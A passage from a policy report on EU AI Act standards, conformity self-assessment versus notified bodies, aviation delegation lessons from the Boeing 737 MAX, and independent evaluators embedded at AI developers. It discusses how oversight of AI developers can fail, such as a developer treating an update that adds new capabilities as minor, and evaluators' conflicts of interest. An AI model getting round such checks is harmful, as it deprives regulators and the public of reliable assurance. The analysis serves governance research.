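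JTC 21 has been preparing its own stopgap, a technical report describing what the coming standards are likely to contain. The report could be quite useful to a company that wants to start work early, as long as the final standards don't differ much from it.

### Standards and models on the same calendar

The EU also waited for standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices. The European Commission requested them in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

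| Standard | Request | End point | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First for the AI Act (quality management) | May 2023 | Adopted July 2026 | 38 |
| The same standard | May 2023 | Cited October 2026 | 41 |
| AI cybersecurity | May 2023 | Planned publication January 2027 | 44 |
| Radio equipment cybersecurity | August 2022 | Cited January 2025 | 30 |
| First for the Cyber Resilience Act | February 2025 | Published November 2026 | 21 |

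The starting point affects how much slower AI looks than the other two subjects. The Commission requested the AI standards more than a year before the law was final, and the Cyber Resilience Act's standards more than three months after that law was signed. Counting from the date of each law, the first standard took about 25 months in both cases, so the early request for AI may have gained very little time. The rest of the AI standards are taking considerably longer.

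AI capabilities changed a lot during those 41 months. Before April 2025, the month of the first deadline, no model could complete the British AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks. A year later Mythos Preview completed most of them, and the EU's standards bodies had still not adopted their first AI standard.

The final stages alone take long enough that a test could fall behind the best models. Public comments on EN 18286 closed 8.7 months before its citation. The British institute has two estimates of how quickly hacking ability doubles, eight months and 4.7 months, which would mean 2.1-fold or 3.6-fold growth over that period. Mythos Preview's jump on Epoch AI's index also suggests rapid growth. If a standard contained a hacking test well matched to the best models when comments closed, the best models could be two to four times as capable by the time the test had legal force.

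Extending these growth rates back over the whole 41 months would be misleading, because the institute made both estimates in the last year of that period. The rates also cover only hacking, and the standards are mostly for other things. A tool that ranks job applicants, for example, may treat older people unfairly in much the same way in 2027 as it did in 2023, so a standard that takes four years could still be useful.

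EN 18286 should also stay useful much longer than a hacking test would. It requires a company to control its development process, keep records and assign responsibilities, and none of this becomes obsolete when a new model appears. The standards on accuracy and robustness probably fall in between. JTC 21's draft on computer vision, for example, describes how to choose and interpret measures of a system's quality. A method for calculating an error rate can remain valid longer than the test images, which someone has to keep replacing.

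But the standards that age slowly also do not specify how well a system must perform. A company could follow EN 18286 in every detail and still sell software that wrongly rejects a large share of good applicants, because a quality management system does not set an acceptable error rate. Levy and Perl made the same complaint about AI standards in general. The EU has waited longest for the standards that might set numerical limits, and these are the most likely to need revision soon after they appear.

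The Commission has not yet requested a standard for frontier models. If it did so in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first citation would come around May 2030. At the pace of the Cyber Resilience Act, the first standard would appear in October 2028. A standard on either timetable would be useful for matters that change slowly, such as how evaluators record their methods, how much access they get, and how developers report incidents. A fixed limit on hacking ability would be hard to justify, because the committee would be setting it for models that nobody had built yet.

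## Who checks compliance once standards exist

A harmonised standard sets out how a developer can meet a legal requirement. For some AI systems in the EU, a developer that follows one may also assess its own product instead of going to an outside body. Aviation regulators have for decades let manufacturers check much of their own work. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, investigators examined that arrangement far more closely than anyone has examined self-assessment in AI.

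### One system, two routes

The AI Act has a special rule for high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a web page with the Act's text on conformity assessment, a provider that has applied harmonised standards may assess the system itself (internal control) or have a notified body assess it. The provider must use a notified body if no standard or common specification exists, or if it has applied the standard only in part.

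Suppose a company wants to sell museums a camera system that reads visitors' expressions and changes a film to suit their mood. The company plans to start sales in January 2028, a month after the duties for such systems take effect.

If the company has to use a notified body, it follows the steps in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It sends a body of its choice the technical documentation and a description of its quality management system, and declares that it has not applied to another body. The notified body decides whether the quality management system is good enough and then examines the documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data the company used to train and test the system. It can demand more evidence, and if the company's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can also ask for the trained model, but only after exhausting all other reasonable ways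 of checking.

The notified body then issues a certificate or refuses one and gives detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the company has to retrain the system before reapplying. After approval, the company must report any change that could affect compliance. The notified body audits the company periodically and can visit the premises where the company develops the system.

Under internal control, the company's own staff verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examine the technical documentation to decide whether the product complies, and verify that they develop and monitor the product as the documentation describes. The company then signs a declaration of conformity. Nobody outside the company has to see the product before museums can buy it, although authorities can investigate later.

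To qualify for internal control, the company needs standards that cover the Act's requirements for the product itself, from risk management and data to accuracy and cybersecurity. The quality management standard, EN 18286, covers a separate duty of the provider, so even a company that follows it will need a notified body unless the other standards are available in time. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, as it did for radio equipment, the company needs the notified body only for the restricted part. For a system that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

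This rule gives biometric companies a good reason to follow a standard in full, and also a reason to help write a lenient one. It doesn't depend on a company's record or how unusual its design is. The company also decides, at least initially, whether it has applied the standard fully enough to skip the notified body.

### Self-assessment from the start

Most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists are not biometric. For these, which include hiring, education and credit, Article 43(2) requires internal control whether or not a standard exists. A company that sells software for sorting CVs will therefore judge its own accuracy in December 2027, even if its only guide is that accuracy must be "appropriate". A standard would give its staff a benchmark, but the company would still assess itself.

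Legislators explained this choice in the preamble (European Commission, *Recital 125*). They considered outside assessment important for complex and risky systems, but decided to limit it "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers currently have experience in product safety and the risks here are different. A body that tests lifts may know little about whether hiring software treats older applicants fairly, but the developer may not know much about this either, and it has more to gain from a favourable answer.

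The Commission can tighten the rule under Article 43(6), which lets it extend the notified-body route, or parts of it, to the other listed uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It has to consider how well internal control has protected people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity condition could leave this power unused for a long time. Certifiers will hire AI specialists if they expect customers, but they will have few for these uses until the Commission extends the route.

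### What the 2026 amendment left alone

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties, left both rules and the Commission's power to tighten the second unchanged. In Article 43, it replaced only paragraph 3, which covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. The manufacturer could already keep this option for a product with high-risk AI if it also followed standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. The new text clarifies that adding high-risk AI does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. Here too, finished standards can allow the company to do the checking itself. A notified body that already assesses products under these laws may, under certain conditions,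 assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

As its preamble explains, the amendment also makes the AI Office responsible, with some exceptions, for any outside assessment required for a high-risk system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must give the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly but is no longer its only client.

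### A trial on an emotion-recognition system

The museum system above resembles RIOT, a real art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's face and software changes the film in response. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe rebuilding RIOT's emotion-recognition software and taking it through a complete self-assessment. They had no harmonised standards, so they used the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from a German research organisation. They assessed reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions of trustworthiness.

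The rebuilt original picked the right emotion out of four in about 54% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Further tests showed that the model barely favored any answer over the others, even though its accuracy had looked tolerable. Its confidence was about 27%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers, was 1.38, close to the four-answer maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39.

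The researchers enlarged the model from about 1,700 adjustable parameters to more than 300,000. They added training images and labelled them by gender, race and age to compare results between groups. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 79%. They concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's criteria on both dimensions.

The trial is good evidence that a structured self-assessment can improve a product. It also shows why an assessor should run tests as well as read documents, since the original model's main weakness was not visible from the accuracy figure alone. The trial gives less reason to trust the assessment's verdict. The improved system was right only 46% of the time for people aged 70 or over. The researchers accepted this as a known limitation because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main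 audience. They also accepted a gap of nearly eight percentage points between racial groups without stating a limit. If the confidence figure is an average over all predictions, the new model is also overconfident, because its average confidence is 79% and its accuracy is 68%.

An outside assessor might have accepted all of this, but would probably have asked for reasons. The trial had no outside assessor for comparison, so it can't show whether self-assessment was too lenient. Autischer and colleagues say their result has no legal force. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so a company that relied on it to sell such a system in the EU would still need a notified body once the duties apply.

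### How aviation regulators share the work

The FAA's own staff could not check every calculation behind a new airliner, and US law allows the agency to delegate part of the work. At a large manufacturer, it does this through an Organization Designation Authorization, under which selected company employees approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. The FAA decides which approvals to make itself, supervises the employees who handle the rest, and can withdraw a delegation at any time.

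Delegation differs from internal control under the AI Act because a provider using internal control acts for itself, while a Boeing engineer in the authorised unit acts for the FAA. The engineer formally owes loyalty to the FAA but also answers to Boeing, which pays the engineer's salary and decides on promotions.

EASA has a more explicit method for deciding how much of an applicant's compliance work to check. EU certification rules require it to divide that work into groups. For each group, EASA considers how likely the applicant is to have missed a failure to comply and how much harm that could do. It has to take account of how novel the feature is, how complex the design or the proof is, how critical the feature is to safety, and how well the applicant's design organisation has performed in that field. If the risk is low, EASA can accept the applicant's work without verifying it. If new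 information changes its assessment of the risk, EASA revises its involvement.

The AI Act's rule for biometric systems is crude in comparison. A company qualifies for internal control by applying the standards, even if it is new to the business and its system has a feature that nobody considered when writing them. Under EASA's method, officials could let the company check the routine parts and check the unusual part themselves. This approach seems better for AI, because standards are least likely to cover novel capabilities.

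### How a new function came to look old

EASA's method depends on officials finding out what is novel. The Boeing 737 MAX showed what can happen when they don't. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The MAX was an updated version of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967. Its larger engines were mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

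Boeing had a financial reason to describe MCAS as a small change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required its pilots to train in a simulator. The US House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the stabiliser. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

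A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities thought that MCAS should have received closer scrutiny. In its *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), the panel said that MCAS used the stabiliser to change how the pilot's controls felt, which the regulations had never accounted for. The panel believed that FAA technical staff would probably have required an issue paper if they had fully understood this. Writing it might have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main means of raising the nose.

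MCAS originally acted only if the aircraft's nose was too high and g-forces were also strong, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. At those speeds it no longer needed the g-force signal, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

### What the FAA delegated and what it didn't know

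As the project went on, the FAA handed most of the certification work to Boeing's authorised unit, including approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Delegating a minor change to a familiar system would have been ordinary practice, but the FAA did not accurately understand what it was delegating in this case.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given the FAA certification documents detailing the 2016 change to MCAS. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. In 2016, the FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

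According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator test and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) identified a weakness in the tests themselves. Boeing had simulated the stabiliser moving by itself, and assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. It had not simulated the sensor fault that caused the movement in the accidents and also set off several confusing alarms. The most important assumption was therefore the least well tested, as with the 787's batteries.

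Delegation was one cause among several. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including a badly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance records. An advisory committee to the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective and should be improved rather than replaced. FAA engineers might also have missed the danger if the agency had not delegated the work. But they would at least have had to read the safety assessment, and they didn't share Boeing's reasons for wanting MCAS to seem ordinary.

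The FAA also kept the power to ground the aircraft, but used it late. After the first crash, it warned pilots about the fault and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came three months later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other regulators had done so, and lifted the grounding in November 2020.

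### Congress limits delegation

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law targets the weaknesses that investigators had found.

Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how a system can move flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will react to a failure, though it can make an exception for routine tasks. Critical features include novel or unusual ones whose failure could be catastrophic. The FAA must also approve each employee who joins a manufacturer's authorised unit. The law forbids the manufacturer to interfere with these employees' work and protects their right to talk to the FAA directly.

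These changes are sensible, but they have not removed the conflict of interest. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation less likely, but that opportunities for it remained.

A regulator can take back a delegated task and return it gradually, as the FAA did with safety certificates for new Boeing aircraft. Someone has to certify that each newly built aircraft is safe before an airline can fly it. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume for both models, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in the other weeks. The FAA can therefore compare Boeing's decisions with its own on nearly identical aircraft.

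AI developers could easily repeat Boeing's mistake about MCAS. A developer may describe a model update as minor, and believe it, even though a combination of small changes has given the model an ability that no earlier version had. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but a provider using internal control decides for itself whether a modification is substantial. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring a fixed set of capability tests after every update and using the results to decide whether the change was minor.

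### Nine industries compared

Accidents in one industry are a narrow basis for deciding who should check AI. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine systems of oversight. Eight are American and cover aviation, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings and three kinds of cybersecurity. The ninth is the EU's supervision of large online platforms.

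They divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each step. They then rated the industries on several factors, four of which make up what they call criticality: how much harm a product could do to outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies did the most audit work in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, which scored high on criticality. Private auditors did the most for radio devices, financial accounts and credit ratings.

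In their comparison, Stein and colleagues treated unfinished standards as a sign of uncertain risks. They estimated uncertainty from the total length of the relevant international standards and the share still in development. They rated the uncertainty of advanced AI's risks as high because the EU's AI committee, JTC 21, was discussing 12 requests for standards, although they thought a medium rating was also possible.

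In the data, unfinished standards by themselves have little association with public checking. Across the seven industries in the appendix, the rank correlation between the unfinished share of standards and public involvement is about −0.16, close to zero. For example, the unfinished share was about 8% in aviation and 37% in accounting, although public bodies do far more of the checking in aviation. The length of the standards and the other factors must account for most of the pattern.

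The ratings are rough too. Medical software scores high for potential harm, although the event behind the score has a "limited" impact and a probability of 1–5%, which would be low on the paper's own scale. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are somewhat arbitrary and, more fundamentally, that they describe who does the checking but do not measure whether it works. Aviation, for example, scores near the top for public involvement, but the 737 MAX passed despite its safety flaws.

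Their recommendations are still useful because they separate kinds of checking that the AI Act treats together. Public bodies, or auditors they appoint, would test for critical risks when the testing requires sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a developer's governance, most of its security, and its scores on standard benchmarks. A developer should choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test procedure is standardised. Under this approach, a private firm could audit a company against EN 18286, while the government would keep responsibility for testing whether a model can attack a power company.

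Stein and colleagues compared AI with other critical industries and estimated that a large jurisdiction needs hundreds of public staff for AI audits. They also consulted 11 people with experience of AI auditing, and estimated that within a few years each of the more demanding kinds of test could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month per model. They call these figures initial approximations. Even if the figures are much too high, the EU's AI Office, with about 40 safety staff, would have too few people.

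### Government first, private assessors later

ARI, the advocacy group, proposes that the US government at first provide independent assurance, which means verifying that developers meet the standards, that specific systems are safe, and that a company's general safety practices are sound. If a healthy private market develops, the government could gradually transfer this work to assessors it has approved. It would always keep the authority to act when assessors fail.

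ARI and the AI Act's drafters both thought that few outside assessors were ready for AI. The EU left most checks to developers, while ARI would give them to the government. ARI's approach is safer if the government can hire people who understand the technology. If it can't, developers will wait for an overworked agency, or the agency will approve models that it has barely examined. Stein and colleagues give some support to moving checks gradually from government to private auditors. In several of the industries they studied, including aviation and medical products, public bodies first learned from continued access to companies' information, then wrote more standardised guidelines, and private auditors took over some of the work.

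ARI also never proposes letting developers check their own compliance. Article 43(1), by contrast, lets a biometric company drop the notified body and have no outside check once it applies the standards.

Private assessors have conflicts of interest too. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may depend on developers who pay them or buy other services from them. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, covering access to models, payments that depend on the result, and when evaluators should withdraw from a case.

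The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use would avoid this conflict, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to how the government already approves cloud computing services. It concedes that an additional assessor takes time and money, but considers both manageable. But there are only a few such centres, and they would have to learn to test frontier models while doing their existing work for the Defense Department.

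### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers began arranging their own outside assurance in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

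OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access could help with the problem the FAA failed to overcome. An assessor who works alongside a developer's staff is much more likely to hear that a function has changed than an official who reads the documents a company chooses to submit. METR's presence in both companies could be especially valuable, since its staff can notice when one company treats as routine something the other considers dangerous.

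Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that US bank regulators station permanently inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its behaviour, whereas Anthropic can release a model even if METR publishes a critical report on it. Anthropic also grants this access voluntarily, and may not renew it if METR is too critical.

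The limits on publication matter most when the assessor and the company disagree. A company has good reasons to remove trade secrets or instructions for an attack. But OpenAI replaces its models so quickly that even a two-month delay would be serious, because readers might learn about a problem after most customers had moved to the next model. A fair agreement would at least let the assessor state, on the day of release, whether it objects and whether the company has redacted anything that affects the conclusion. The assessor could also send the full report to a regulator in confidence, which would inform officials while protecting the company's secrets.

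### When to hand over checks and when to take them back

EU legislators allowed developers of biometric systems to assess their own compliance only where a standard exists and they have applied it. Evidence from aviation suggests that this is not enough. The kind of standard also matters. If a standard specifies a test, a setup and a pass mark, an outsider can repeat the developer's work and catch a false result. Two honest assessors could reach different verdicts on the same product under a standard that describes only how a company should organise itself.

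Stein and colleagues would let developers choose their auditors once risks are well understood and testing is standardised. A regulator could find out whether that point has come by continuing to test a random share of products itself for a year or two and comparing its verdicts with the developers', as the FAA now does with Boeing. Close agreement would justify handing over more of the testing. If developers kept passing products that the regulator failed, it would know that the standard was too vague or the developers too lenient.

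EASA's rules and the 2020 American law both support having public authorities keep some checks, whatever the standard says. EASA looks at novelty, complexity, criticality and the applicant's record. Congress required the FAA to validate the assumptions behind a critical feature before delegating it. Under a similar approach to AI, a developer could assess itself on everything the standard covers, but an official or independent assessor would have to check any novel capability. The developer would also have to report such capabilities promptly or face penalties that outweigh the commercial advantage of claiming they are not novel.

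ARI wants the government to keep the authority to act when private assessors fail, but it does not define failure. The 737 MAX case suggests some triggers that a regulator could announce in advance, such as a developer concealing a significant change or having serious incidents at a rate well above what it predicted. Pressure on the employees or assessors who do the checking should also count, even before anyone is harmed, because it makes all their earlier findings less credible.

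How quickly a handover of compliance checks can be reversed depends on how it was written into law. The FAA can withdraw a delegation without new legislation, and the Commission can immediately replace a notified body that assesses systems for the AI Office. But to end self-assessment for hiring software, the Commission would have to consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity and then adopt a delegated act. It has no similar power to end self-assessment by biometric companies that apply the standards in full, although it could withdraw or restrict the standards' citation, which would send those companies back to notified bodies.

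A regulator that delegates testing also needs staff who can still do it themselves. When the FAA stopped trusting Boeing to certify finished aircraft, its own inspectors could take over. An AI regulator that delegated testing because it had too few experts would have nobody to take over if it changed its mind. A regulator that plans to delegate should keep a team that regularly tests new models, including models from developers that have given it no cause for concern.
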